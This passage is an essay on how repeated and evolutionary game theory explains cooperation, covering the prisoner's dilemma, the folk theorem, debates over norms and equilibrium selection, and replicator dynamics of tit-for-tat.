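# Repeated and evolutionary game theory as an explanation of cooperation in societies, and its limits

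## The dilemma of cooperation and the tools for studying it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Economists use it to analyse auctions and price wars, and biologists use it to analyse contests between animals. One of its oldest problems concerns cooperation, which here means an act that benefits someone else more than it harms the person who does it. If everyone in a group cooperates, everyone ends up better off than if nobody does, but each member would do better still by accepting the benefits without cooperating. Societies nevertheless depend on cooperation. People return favours, and they pay taxes even though one person's taxes make almost no difference to the government's budget.

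From the 1970s onward, many economists and biologists came to believe that game theory could solve the problem of cooperation it had raised, through repetition. People who expect to meet again have a selfish reason to treat each other well, and habits of this kind can spread through a population by natural selection or by imitation. Other scholars think that people cooperate because they care about fairness, or because courts and other institutions penalize cheating, and that repeated meetings explain much less than the theorists supposed. Weighing these positions requires a few concepts, most of which were developed around 1950 in the mathematics department at Princeton and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica that the US Air Force funded.

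### Games, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a payoff for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. It can stand for money or years of freedom, and in biology it stands for expected offspring. A strategy is a complete plan of play. If two people choose once and at the same time, a strategy is just a choice. If they play ten rounds and see each other's moves, a strategy specifies what to do in each round for every possible history of earlier rounds, so "cooperate until the other person cheats, then never again" is a single strategy. Payoffs can reflect anything a player cares about, including her neighbour's troubles. Most of the literature on cooperation nonetheless counts only material gain, and much of the later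 dispute is about that decision.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought game theory to economists in 1944, but their account of play without binding agreements mostly covered contests between two people in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In 1950 John Nash, then a graduate student at Princeton, removed both restrictions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) test for this by asking whether anyone would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same time. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose at random between strategies.

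The definition of a Nash equilibrium covers only changes that one player makes alone, so an equilibrium can be an outcome that all the players dislike. The definition also assumes no outside enforcement, so a promise matters only if keeping it is in the player's interest. If a court would punish a broken promise, theorists who follow Nash add the court to the model and look for the equilibria of the larger game.

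### The prisoner's dilemma, the donation game and the public goods game

In the spring of 1950 Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, needed an example for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. He had seen some payoffs on a blackboard at RAND and made up a story to fit them, now known as the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two prisoners in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, each serves a medium sentence, and if both stay silent, each serves a short one. Whatever the other does, each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing. So both confess, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

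Theorists write the general case with four payoffs: T, the temptation to defect against a cooperative partner; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the payoff of the sucker who cooperates alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. For repeated play, as in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024), they usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than they would by always cooperating.

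The donation game is the simplest prisoner's dilemma, and it serves as the benchmark in work as recent as *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026). Each player decides whether to pay a cost c in order to give the other a benefit b, with b greater than c. To pay is to cooperate and to refuse is to defect. With b = 3 and c = 1, the figures in all the worked examples from here on, a player's own payoffs are these:

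| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting brings 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. Because defection is better in both cases, game theorists call it the dominant choice. Its advantage is always 1, because helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does. A player can reach this conclusion knowing only his own payoffs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 0 when they could have had 2 each. Since every act of help creates a net gain of 2, the average payoff in a population is twice the rate at which its members cooperate.

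The same structure appears in trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of Bill and Rose, who each own a cap in the colour the other prefers. Each would most like to receive the other's cap and keep their own. If both act on that preference, no exchange takes place, although both would rather swap than not. Any market has to overcome this difficulty or find a way round it.

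The standard model for more than two people is the public goods game. Each of n players may put a sum c into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor m greater than 1 and divided equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. Each contribution returns mc/n to the person who made it, which is less than c as long as m is smaller than n. Suppose four people can each contribute 1 and m is 2. If all contribute, each ends up 1 ahead. If one holds back while the other three contribute, he gains 1.5 and they gain 0.5 each. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0, and this is the equilibrium. The donation game is the two-person case. For example, when c is 4 and m is 1.5, a contributor ends up 1 poorer and makes the other player 3 richer.

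Some group problems are less severe. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a measure needs thirteen votes and has twenty-five supporters, each of whom finds voting a small nuisance. A supporter who expects exactly twelve others to vote is better off voting, because that vote decides the outcome. It is an equilibrium for exactly thirteen supporters to vote, and also for none to vote. Researchers who model a shared resource as a public goods game assume that there is no such threshold, and therefore that the problem is harder.

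### A hundred rounds at RAND

The payoffs that Tucker saw on the blackboard came from an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, ran in January 1950 to see whether real people would reach Nash's equilibrium. They had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row. Mutual cooperation gave the two players half a point and one point respectively, while mutual defection gave them nothing and half a point. If both had defected in every round, as the equilibrium requires, they would have finished with 0 and 50 points. Cooperating throughout would have earned them 50 and 100.

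They cooperated often. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, the player with the poorer payoffs cooperated 68 times and his partner 78 times. The better-placed player saw the value of cooperating early on, and after about ten rounds both were more or less settled into cooperating. The other player still defected occasionally because he resented his smaller share, and each time his partner retaliated on the next move. Both wrote comments as they played, one of which reads "The stinker." They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. The disadvantaged player defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

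Flood concluded that the theory needed work, and in *Some Experimental Games* (1958) he suggested adding a principle by which bargainers split the difference. Nash, who had commented on a draft, thought the experiment had tested something other than the theory, because a hundred rounds between the same two people make up one long game with its own strategies, including reward and retaliation. How people play that game is poor evidence of how they would play a one-shot game, in which the players meet only once.

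Flood printed ten sentences of these comments as a footnote to his 1952 report, and they anticipated much later work. Nash separated games with a fixed number of rounds from games that go on indefinitely. For indefinite games he described the strategy now called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the partner defects and to defect from then on, and noted that two players who both use it can be in equilibrium. He also saw that when the number of rounds is fixed, defection in every round remains the only equilibrium, as Friedman and Oprea (2012) recount in *A Continuous Dilemma*. Alchian and Williams knew that they would play a hundred rounds, so the equilibrium prediction for their game was still constant defection. Nash explained their departure from it by adding that people cannot be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves.

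### The known last round

The reasoning he had in mind is backward induction. Suppose two people know that they will play the donation game exactly 100 times. After round 100, neither player can reward or punish the other, so both defect, as they would in a one-shot game. Both can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in round 99 will change what happens in round 100, and they defect in round 99 as well. The same argument applies to round 98 and to every earlier round. Threats do not help, because the worst a partner can do to a defector is withhold help, and near the end the partner was going to do that anyway. Both players earn nothing, although they could have earned 200 points each. The conclusion is the same if they are unsure of the exact number of rounds but know the maximum.

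As a prediction of behavior, this argument requires much more of people than the one for the one-shot game, where players only had to know their own payoffs. Each player must now expect the partner to follow a hundred steps of reasoning, and to expect the same of them. The incentive to defect early is also weak, as Roy Radner worked out in 1986 and the donation game illustrates. Suppose two players each cooperate as long as the other does, and differ only in the round in which they plan to start defecting. A player who moves one round ahead of the partner gains 1 point, however long the game. A player who plans to wait until round 100 loses at most 2 points compared with the best possible timing, while one who defects from the start can lose nearly 200. Players who are content to come within a couple of points of the maximum therefore have good reason to wait, and if both do, cooperation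 lasts almost to the end.

Laboratory behaviour lies between the two arguments. In the ten-round experiments that Friedman and Oprea review, subjects play the whole game many times against new partners, so they can learn the logic. Most still cooperate at first, but cooperation begins to decline around the fifth round and is rare after the eighth. In Friedman and Oprea's own experiment, pairs of students played for sixty seconds and then changed partners. Among practised subjects, mutual cooperation was zero when they could choose only once in the sixty seconds, about 30 percent when there were eight rounds, and close to 80 percent when they could switch at any instant. All of these games had a known end. Cooperation rose with the number of chances to respond, much as Radner's arithmetic would suggest.

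Few relationships outside the laboratory have an announced last round. Neighbours and trading partners usually deal with each other until something unforeseen intervenes. Game theorists model such open-ended relationships with a continuation weight, δ (delta), which is the value now of one point earned in the next round. It equals the chance that the next round takes place multiplied by the player's patience, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps if it arrives one round later. If the chance is 0.9 and patience is 0.95, δ is 0.855. δ lies between 0 and 1. A point two rounds away is worth δ², and a point three rounds away is worth δ³. One point per round, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, which is 10 points when δ is 0.9 but only 1.5 when δ is one third.

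A game of this kind will almost certainly end at some time, but nobody knows in advance which round will be the last, so backward induction has no starting point. A constant δ is an idealisation, since two shopkeepers, for example, both know that they will not be trading in a hundred and fifty years. Radner's calculation suggests that such a distant end should matter very little to them.

### Repeated play and changing populations

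Nash's definition of equilibrium leaves open what keeps players at an equilibrium and how they reach it. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) states that when people in the donation game treat a partner as that partner has treated them, full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if δ is greater than c/b, here one third. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and by the folk theorem so is almost everything in between once players are patient enough.

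Nash had sketched the other line of inquiry, about how behaviour changes in a population, in unpublished pages of his dissertation. The economist Jörgen Weibull explains them in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues. Nash imagined large populations from which players are drawn at random for each game. The players need not understand the game or reason about it, and only learn from experience which strategies bring higher payoffs. If average behaviour settles down, it settles at an equilibrium. Biologists later arrived at the same idea independently, with inherited behaviour in place of experience and offspring in place of payoffs. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. In the replicator dynamics, the standard equation for this process,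 strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

In the one-shot donation game, if a fraction x of the population cooperates and partners meet at random, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x. Defectors earn 1 point more at every value of x, so selection shrinks the share of cooperators until none remain. The average payoff, 2x, falls with it. Selection makes the population worse off at each step, even though the individuals who spread are those who earn the most.

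### Three different questions

Writers on cooperation often treat whether cooperation can be sustained, how it would arise, and why actual people cooperate as one question. Equilibrium analysis directly addresses whether it can be sustained. If mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is 0.9, neither partner in a cooperating pair gains by defecting. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium at that δ, so the analysis doesn't explain why a given pair or society cooperates rather than defects.

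Whether cooperation arises depends on the strategies a population starts with. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. If one such player joins a population of unconditional defectors, it loses 1 point in the first round with each partner and gains nothing afterwards, while the defectors lose nothing among themselves. A strategy that would be secure if everyone used it can therefore fail when it is rare. Imitation is a further obstacle because, as Weibull points out, people who only copy strategies already in use will never adopt a better one that nobody has tried.

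Why people cooperate is an empirical question, but records of their choices seldom settle it. Somebody who helps a regular partner may be calculating the value of future help, may like the partner, or may have misunderstood the game. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tried to separate these explanations by having subjects play against robots they knew were using grim trigger, while varying the chance that the game would continue. Because the robots' responses were known, the experimenters could work out whether cooperating was the more profitable choice, and so distinguish correct calculation from a bias towards or against cooperating and from mistakes.

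Researchers have disagreed about how much people cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma almost since the game was devised. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if the dilemma were repeated, but several early experimenters found too little cooperation to support them. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found much more and attributed the difference mainly to economists and psychologists using different techniques. Behavior in the rounds just before a known end has been especially hard to explain. David Kreps and three co-authors proposed in 1982 that a slight doubt about whether the partner is selfish gives a selfish player reason to appear cooperative until late in the game. Another proposal is that many people are altruistic. Russell Cooper and his colleagues tested both in 1996 and found neither adequate.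 Cooperation declined steadily, whereas the Kreps model implies a sudden collapse, and some subjects still cooperated in the final round, when a reputation could no longer benefit them.

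## The view that repetition makes cooperation rational

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes asked why a selfish person should keep a promise once the other side has kept theirs. He described a fool who thinks it reasonable to break any covenant he benefits from breaking. Hobbes answered that no group would knowingly accept such a man, and that a man without a group does not survive long. The fool therefore has a reason to keep his covenants, because he depends on future dealings with others. But Hobbes did not trust this incentive to hold a country together, and he concluded that people need a sovereign strong enough to punish them.

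David Hume relied on future dealings more heavily. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Neither expects the other to return a day's help, so each harvests alone and both lose part of their crops. Hume thought people get out of this position by learning that a service done today will be returned later, which they can learn even if they feel no kindness towards each other. But he thought only a government could organise large undertakings, such as a thousand people draining a meadow.

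Economists came to the same idea by studying markets. Martin Shubik applied it in 1959 to industries with a few large firms, which do better if none of them undercuts the others. Friedman (1971) generalized it in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). He showed that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the stage game, the single encounter that they repeat. Michael Taylor, a political theorist, used the idea to argue against Hobbes in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976). If neighbours who expect to go on meeting can enforce cooperation among themselves, the prisoner's dilemma alone does not show that they need a state.

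The economist Ken Binmore has since extended the argument to morality as a whole. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he calls himself a Hobbist but does not claim that everyone is selfish. He accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers and that a few will make large ones. Behavioural economists think these sacrifices matter far more than he allows. Binmore argues that a society cannot depend on such sacrifices, because sooner or later somebody finds a loophole and others follow. He cites a survey in which the share of Americans who thought it acceptable to cheat on their taxes rose from 11 to 17 percent in five years. The head of the tax service explained that honest taxpayers who see others cheating come to feel like chumps. Binmore thinks that if the service stopped auditing returns, there would soon be too little money for public services.

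The bolder part of the view is that people can often do without outside penalties such as tax audits, because people who cooperate can penalise anyone who doesn't by refusing to go on cooperating.

### What a defector gives up

Suppose two people play the donation game again and again with continuation weight δ. One of them uses grim trigger, so a single defection by her partner ends her help for good. If he helps in every round, he earns b − c each time, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. If he defects now, he receives b and pays nothing. She will not help again, so his best course from then on is to stop helping too, and he earns nothing more. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

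(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb. Taking b from both sides and changing the signs leaves δb ≥ c, or

δ ≥ c/b.

The player gains nothing by delaying defection, because he faces the same comparison in whatever round he plans to defect. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 2.5 points and defection 3, so he defects. At δ = 1/3, both are worth 3. At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 10 points and defection is still worth 3.

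If both players are perfectly patient, a one-in-three chance of meeting again is enough to sustain cooperation, because the recipient of help gains three times what the helper gives up. If the recipient gained only a tenth more than the helper gave up, δ would have to be at least 0.91.

The same condition applies to some gentler strategies, including tit-for-tat. In *Cooperation* (2007), Bowles and Gintis, two economists who reject the repeated-game view, consider a player who defects against tit-for-tat for some number of rounds and then goes back to cooperating. The condition is the same however many rounds he defects. At δ = 0.8, for instance, a single defection earns him 3. In the next round he cooperates while his partner retaliates, which loses him 0.8 in present value. Cooperation then resumes and is worth 6.4 in present value. The total is 8.6, compared with 10 for never defecting.

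No other pair of strategies lowers the threshold. Losing all future help is the worst that can happen to a defector, and any arrangement that gives one player more to lose gives the other less, so defection in every round is the only equilibrium below c/b. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the change at the threshold is abrupt. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is one half. Just below it, nobody ever cooperates in equilibrium, while at one half, cooperation in every round is one of many equilibria.

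### Why threats must be credible

This derivation assumed that the injured player would carry out her threat, but Nash's definition does not require that she would. If the threat works, nobody defects, and the players never find out whether she would have carried it out. Game theorists therefore usually require a stronger condition, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies must be in equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed those strategies.

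Tit-for-tat fails this test. Suppose two players use tit-for-tat at δ = 0.8, and one of them has just defected once. If the other retaliates, as her strategy requires, he will retaliate one round later, and they will take turns helping and defecting. Her payoffs will be 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, worth about 6.1. If she overlooks the defection, both go on cooperating and she gets 10, so she would rather overlook it. But if he can count on that, he does better by defecting, because he gets 3 now and 8 from later rounds, which is more than the 10 he gets from cooperating.

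Grim trigger's threat is credible because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the stage game. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect for ever, and the best reply to that is to defect too. The threat is also very harsh, since a single mistake ends the relationship's value for good. More patient players can sustain cooperation with a milder threat. Suppose they answer any defection with one round in which both defect, and then start afresh. At δ = 0.8, a defector gets 3, then nothing, then a relationship worth 6.4 in present terms. The total is 9.4, which is less than the 10 from continued cooperation. This milder threat is enough to deter defection whenever δ is at least one half.

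### The folk theorem

Repetition can support outcomes other than full cooperation. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, so they called the result the folk theorem. It concerns each player's average payoff per round, which is the total multiplied by 1 − δ, and it depends on two definitions.

A set of average payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can produce it by some mixture of the stage game's outcomes, for example by alternating between them. A player's guaranteed minimum is the lowest payoff the others can hold him to when he responds as well as he can. In the donation game it is 0, because the worst the other player can do is refuse to help, and the first player can refuse too. No equilibrium gives anyone less than the guaranteed minimum, because a player getting less could do better by responding as well as he can in every round.

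Fudenberg and Maskin proved the version that is now standard. For any feasible payoffs that give each of two players more than the guaranteed minimum, there is some δ below 1 such that, for every higher δ, a subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those average payoffs. The same holds for three or more players if the set of such payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, which roughly means that one player's payoff can change without everyone else's changing in step.

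The theorem assumes that all players see everything anyone has done. In *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), Wolitzky, an economist at MIT, considers this a strong assumption even in small groups, and in large groups it is one of several reasons the theorem is a poor guide.

The difficulty in the proof is again making the punishment credible. In the simplest strategy, everyone follows the agreed plan and holds anyone who departs from it to his guaranteed minimum forever. This is a Nash equilibrium when δ is high, but the punishment may also hurt the punishers, who would then rather stop. Friedman avoided the problem by having everyone revert to an equilibrium of the stage game after any departure. A player then keeps to the plan if his largest gain from one departure is no more than δ/(1 − δ) times the amount by which the plan beats the stage-game equilibrium in each round. In the donation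 game the gain is 1 and the difference is 2, so δ must again be at least one third.

Friedman's method supports every outcome the folk theorem allows in the donation game, because mutual defection holds both players to their guaranteed minimum. In some other games, players can push each other's payoffs below those of any equilibrium of the stage game, and the folk theorem includes outcomes that only these harsher threats can support. In the 1970s, Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein showed how to make such threats credible if players do not discount the future. In their strategies, the other players punish an offender just long enough to cancel his gain. Anyone who fails to punish is treated as an offender too, as is anyone who fails to punish him, and so on.

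With discounting, this chain of punishments can break. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher loses 2 points a round while the offender gets 0. Each punishment then has to be longer than the one before it to make the earlier one worth carrying out, and because distant rounds count for little, eventually no punishment is long enough.

Their own solution for two players is for both to share in the punishment. After any departure from the plan, each keeps the other's payoff low for a fixed number of rounds, and then they return to the plan. If either stops early, the count starts again, so both put up with the bad rounds to get back to the good ones. With more players, mutual punishment may be impossible, so the punishers receive a reward instead. Once the punishment is over, the group moves to a new plan in which each punisher earns slightly more than he would have if he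 had shirked and become the next offender.

The condition about dimensions makes such rewards possible. In another of their examples, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender. Any two players could hold the third to 0, but no subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below one quarter.

### Three equilibria at the same δ

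The donation game at δ = 0.8 illustrates the range of outcomes the theorem allows. In each row of the table, both players follow the pattern described until one of them departs from it, and then both defect forever.

| Pattern | Total for each player | Total after departing from it in round 1 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both help in every round | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Both help in every second round, starting with the first | 5.6 | 3 | 1.1 |
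| Neither ever helps | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A player who departs from any of the three patterns ends up worse off. In the middle pattern, a player who helped in an off round would lose 1 point and also end the cooperation. So all three patterns are subgame perfect equilibria for the same two people with the same costs, benefits and patience.

The players need not do equally well. Suppose she helps in every round and he helps only in every second one, with the same threat enforcing both patterns. Her payoffs are 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, worth 3.3 in total, and his are 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on, worth 12.2. Even in a round when he gives her nothing, she gets 1.7 points from going along and 0 from refusing, so she has no reason to refuse unless she can change what he expects of her. With enough patience on both sides, there are equilibria in which one player averages almost 2.7 a round and the other barely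 more than 0. The repetition that gives self-interested people a reason to cooperate can also give one of them a reason to accept exploitation.

### Which equilibrium, and how players reach it

Bowles and Gintis's main objection concerns this abundance of equilibria. The folk theorem establishes that cooperative equilibria exist, but it doesn't explain which of the many equilibria a group will end up in or how its members would get there. Bowles and Gintis compare it with the theory of competitive markets, in which economists proved that prices exist at which every market clears and then imagined an auctioneer to find them. Repeated-game theorists need a similar figure to assign each player a part, whom Bowles and Gintis call the "missing choreographer".

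The difficulty arises even with two well-meaning players. Suppose she follows the first pattern in the table and he follows the second. Both help in the first round. In the second round she helps again, but he withholds help, as his pattern prescribes. She takes this for a betrayal, and he regards her help as a departure from the pattern. Both defect from then on, so she ends up with 1.2 points and he with 4.4, instead of 10 each. Their strategies belong to different cooperative equilibria. A Nash equilibrium requires each player to expect the others to play their parts, and the payoffs do not produce those expectations. Wolitzky acknowledges that his results for larger groups assume coordination on the desired equilibrium, and he knew of no work on whether such coordination gets harder in repeated games as groups grow.

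Models that add realism by letting players slightly doubt that their partner is selfish, such as the one by Kreps and his co-authors, tend to have fewer equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the number depends on what exactly the players suspect. In a long enough game between two players, a theorist can support any outcome covered by the folk theorem, or come arbitrarily close to it, by choosing the right kind of irrationality, however unlikely that irrationality is. Selecting an equilibrium therefore requires choosing which suspicion to assume. They add that this approach may still help a theorist who is prepared to argue that some kinds of irrationality are more likely than others.

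The abundance of equilibria also makes the repeated-game explanation hard to refute. If one village shares its harvest and its neighbour does not, the theory can treat both as equilibria. If the first village stops sharing, it has moved from one equilibrium to another. The theory does predict that nobody will remain for long in an arrangement that leaves them below their guaranteed minimum, and that nobody will cooperate in the donation game when δ is below c/b. Experimenters can test these predictions in a laboratory by setting δ, b and c, but an observer in a village would have to estimate those values, as well as what people know about one another's conduct. With four uncertain quantities, it is usually possible to find values that fit.

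### Norms as the selecting device

Binmore accepts that there are many equilibria and builds his account of morality on this. In his view, social norms select an equilibrium, and they evolved because they let people coordinate in the games of everyday life. Driving on the left is a simple case, since each driver has a reason to do it once the others do. Moral rules work the same way on harder problems. People use them to know which of the available equilibria their society is in, and therefore what to expect and whom to punish. A norm survives only if it selects an equilibrium of the games people actually play, because otherwise individuals would learn that they do better by ignoring it.

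Binmore thinks the sense of fairness is the most important of these devices. He argues that its underlying form is close to the philosopher John Rawls's original position, in which people agree on an arrangement without knowing which place in it they will occupy. The economist Paul Seabright objected that self-interested bargaining could choose an equilibrium just as well, which would make fairness unnecessary. Binmore replied that bargaining often does replace fairness in modern commerce, but that our ancestors had to coordinate before they had a language to bargain in. He added that people still appeal to fairness when negotiating is impossible or not worth the trouble.

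Binmore's best example comes from the Orma, an East African people with whom the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a public goods game. They contributed generously, although they faced no punishment for keeping their money. When Ensminger first described the game to her research assistants, they at once called it the harambee game, after the Swahili word for village collections for projects such as a school. Villagers who do not pay their share of a real harambee face strict penalties from their neighbours. Binmore concludes that the Orma brought into the experiment a norm that is an equilibrium of their life at home, where the game repeats and neighbours punish free-riders. National and regional collections, which neighbours cannot police, are corrupt, as he would expect. Ensminger suggested only that the Orma might have brought the norm with them. People seem to have played the game once,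 and one such experiment cannot show whether they gave out of a habit learned under threat or because they like being generous.

Research on schools and wells in western Kenya is consistent with Binmore's reading. Wolitzky reports that Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty found that schools in ethnically mixed areas received less funding, and that school committee minutes there recorded less pressure on parents who had not paid. Miguel and Gugerty argue that people can sanction members of their own group more easily than outsiders. Wolitzky notes that their formal model assumes this difference rather than deriving it from repeated play.

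Herbert Gintis has also objected that watching and punishing one's neighbours is burdensome, so selfish people would leave it to others. Binmore answers that watching takes almost no effort in a small community, and that his own neighbours in a village enjoyed keeping track of him and his odd friends. Punishment can start with mild disapproval and grow only if the offender persists. People who treat an outcast as a member in good standing risk their own standing, so they also have a reason to punish. This everyday version of the folk theorem's chain of punishments is a convincing answer for villages.

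The reply about norms is harder to accept as a defence of the original claim. Suppose that two communities face the same costs and benefits and are equally patient, but one has a norm of mutual help and the other has a norm of keeping to oneself. Since interactions are repeated in both, the difference must come from the norms and whatever history produced them. Bowles and Gintis accept that norms coordinate people. They point out that sociologists and anthropologists have found processes for aligning expectations in virtually every society, and they propose "focal rules" of their own that would do this. But they object that game theory has to borrow these rules from other disciplines. It is useful to know that repetition limits which norms can last among self-interested people, but this does not by itself explain why a given society cooperates.

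It is also unclear whether competition among norms would favour cooperative ones. Bowles and Gintis describe an industry in which every firm has a zero-tolerance rule, so that all its members stop cooperating as soon as they notice a single defection. Some defections are accidents, and each one sets off a punishment that lowers the firm's earnings. A firm that lets one defection pass punishes less often and earns more, so its rivals copy it. A firm that lets two pass then does better still, and the punishments that sustained cooperation gradually disappear. The argument assumes that groups can punish only by withdrawing cooperation from everybody, so it applies less to Binmore's villagers, who can shun one person at a time. But it means that a norm can be an equilibrium within each group and still become less common across groups. An analysis of equilibrium alone therefore cannot settle whether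 norms of reciprocity spread or die out, because that depends on how strategies compete in a changing population.

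## The view that evolution produces reciprocity

Biologists who study cooperation ask which behaviours become more common over the generations, rather than which arrangements reasoning players could sustain. Their answer has to apply to bacteria and birds as well as to people. Individuals start out with different habits, and those whose habits are most successful leave the most offspring or attract the most imitators. This process determines which habits the population ends up with, without anyone having to choose or expect an equilibrium. If the approach works, it explains how a group could arrive at cooperation, something Bowles and Gintis found missing from the folk theorem.

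Natural selection favours whatever raises an individual's own reproduction relative to that of others, so it is puzzling that individuals help others to their own detriment. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained part of this. A gene that makes animals help their relatives can spread, because the relatives are likely to carry the same gene. But people and some animals also help individuals from outside the family. Stevens and Duque (2016) credit the biologist Robert Trivers with removing the need for shared genes from the explanation. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), he presented a model in which an altruistic act can benefit the altruist if the recipient later returns it, and selection works against cheaters who take help and give none. He applied the model to human beings, to the warning cries of birds, and to cleaning symbioses, such as those in which small fish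 eat parasites off larger fish that could swallow them.

Trivers also proposed that much of human emotional life, including friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust, suspicion, guilt and anger at cheats, evolved to regulate these exchanges. He thought everyone has both altruistic and cheating tendencies, and that upbringing affects which a person shows. If emotions evolved this way, the contrast between self-interest and kindness is less sharp than in the economists' models, because someone who repays a favour out of gratitude is not calculating, even if gratitude exists because it benefited his ancestors.

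### Evolutionary stability and the replicator equation

John Maynard Smith's evolutionarily stable strategy gave biologists an exact test for whether a common behaviour would stay common. Suppose nearly everyone uses strategy S and a few individuals use M. S is stable against M if it earns more against S than M does, or if the two earn the same against S and S earns more against M than M does. Because M is rare, almost every partner uses S, so payoffs against M matter only when the two strategies do equally well against S.

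In the repeated donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, two tit-for-tat players earn 10 each. A player who always defects earns only 3 against tit-for-tat, so constant defection cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat cannot invade a population of constant defectors either, because a lone tit-for-tat player earns −1 against them, while they earn 0 from each other. Whether a population keeps cooperating or defecting therefore depends on its initial mix of strategies.

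Tit-for-tat does not pass Maynard Smith's full test, however. In a tit-for-tat population, someone who always cooperates earns 10 with everybody, as the others do, and the tie-break is also a tie. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used a weaker requirement in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). A strategy is "collectively stable" if no newcomer can earn strictly more than the natives. Tit-for-tat meets this requirement when δ is high enough, which in the donation game means at least one third. The difference between the two definitions matters because theorists later proved that no strategy passes Maynard Smith's test in the repeated game when players make no errors.

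Both definitions apply to a strategy that is already common. To follow a strategy as its numbers change, theorists use the replicator equation. If x is the share of the population using a strategy, f is the average payoff to that strategy and f̄ is the average payoff in the whole population, then

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

The left side is the rate at which the share changes. A strategy grows faster the more its payoff exceeds the average. With only two strategies, tit-for-tat (T) and constant defection (D), substituting f̄ = x·f_T + (1 − x)·f_D gives

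dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_T − f_D),

where x is the share of tit-for-tat. The first two factors are positive whenever both strategies are present, so the direction of change depends only on which strategy earns more. At δ = 0.8, each player's expected total from one relationship is as follows.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses tit-for-tat | 10 | −1 |
| Player always defects | 3 | 0 |

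If partners meet at random, tit-for-tat earns 10x − (1 − x), or 11x − 1, and defection earns 3x. The difference is 8x − 1, which gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(8x − 1).

Tit-for-tat therefore shrinks when it makes up less than one eighth of the population and spreads when it makes up more. At a share of 10 percent, it earns 0.1 on average and defection earns 0.3. At 20 percent, it earns 1.2 and defection earns 0.6, and its lead widens as its share grows, until no defectors are left.

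The threshold for any b, c and δ is c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)). With b = 3 and c = 1, it is about 6 percent when δ is 0.9 and 50 percent when δ is 0.5. It reaches 100 percent when δ is one third, the same point at which cooperation stops being an equilibrium for rational players. Reciprocity is therefore possible under the same conditions in both approaches, but in the evolutionary one it spreads only if enough of the population already reciprocates.

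### How a rare strategy gets started

A new habit usually starts with one individual or a few, far fewer than one eighth of any sizeable population. In a 1981 article in *Science*, also titled "The Evolution of Cooperation", Axelrod and Hamilton asked whether a cooperative strategy could do well among many different rivals, whether it could resist invasion once it was common, and how it could get started where nobody cooperated. They concluded that, to get started, cooperators need to meet each other more often than they would by chance.

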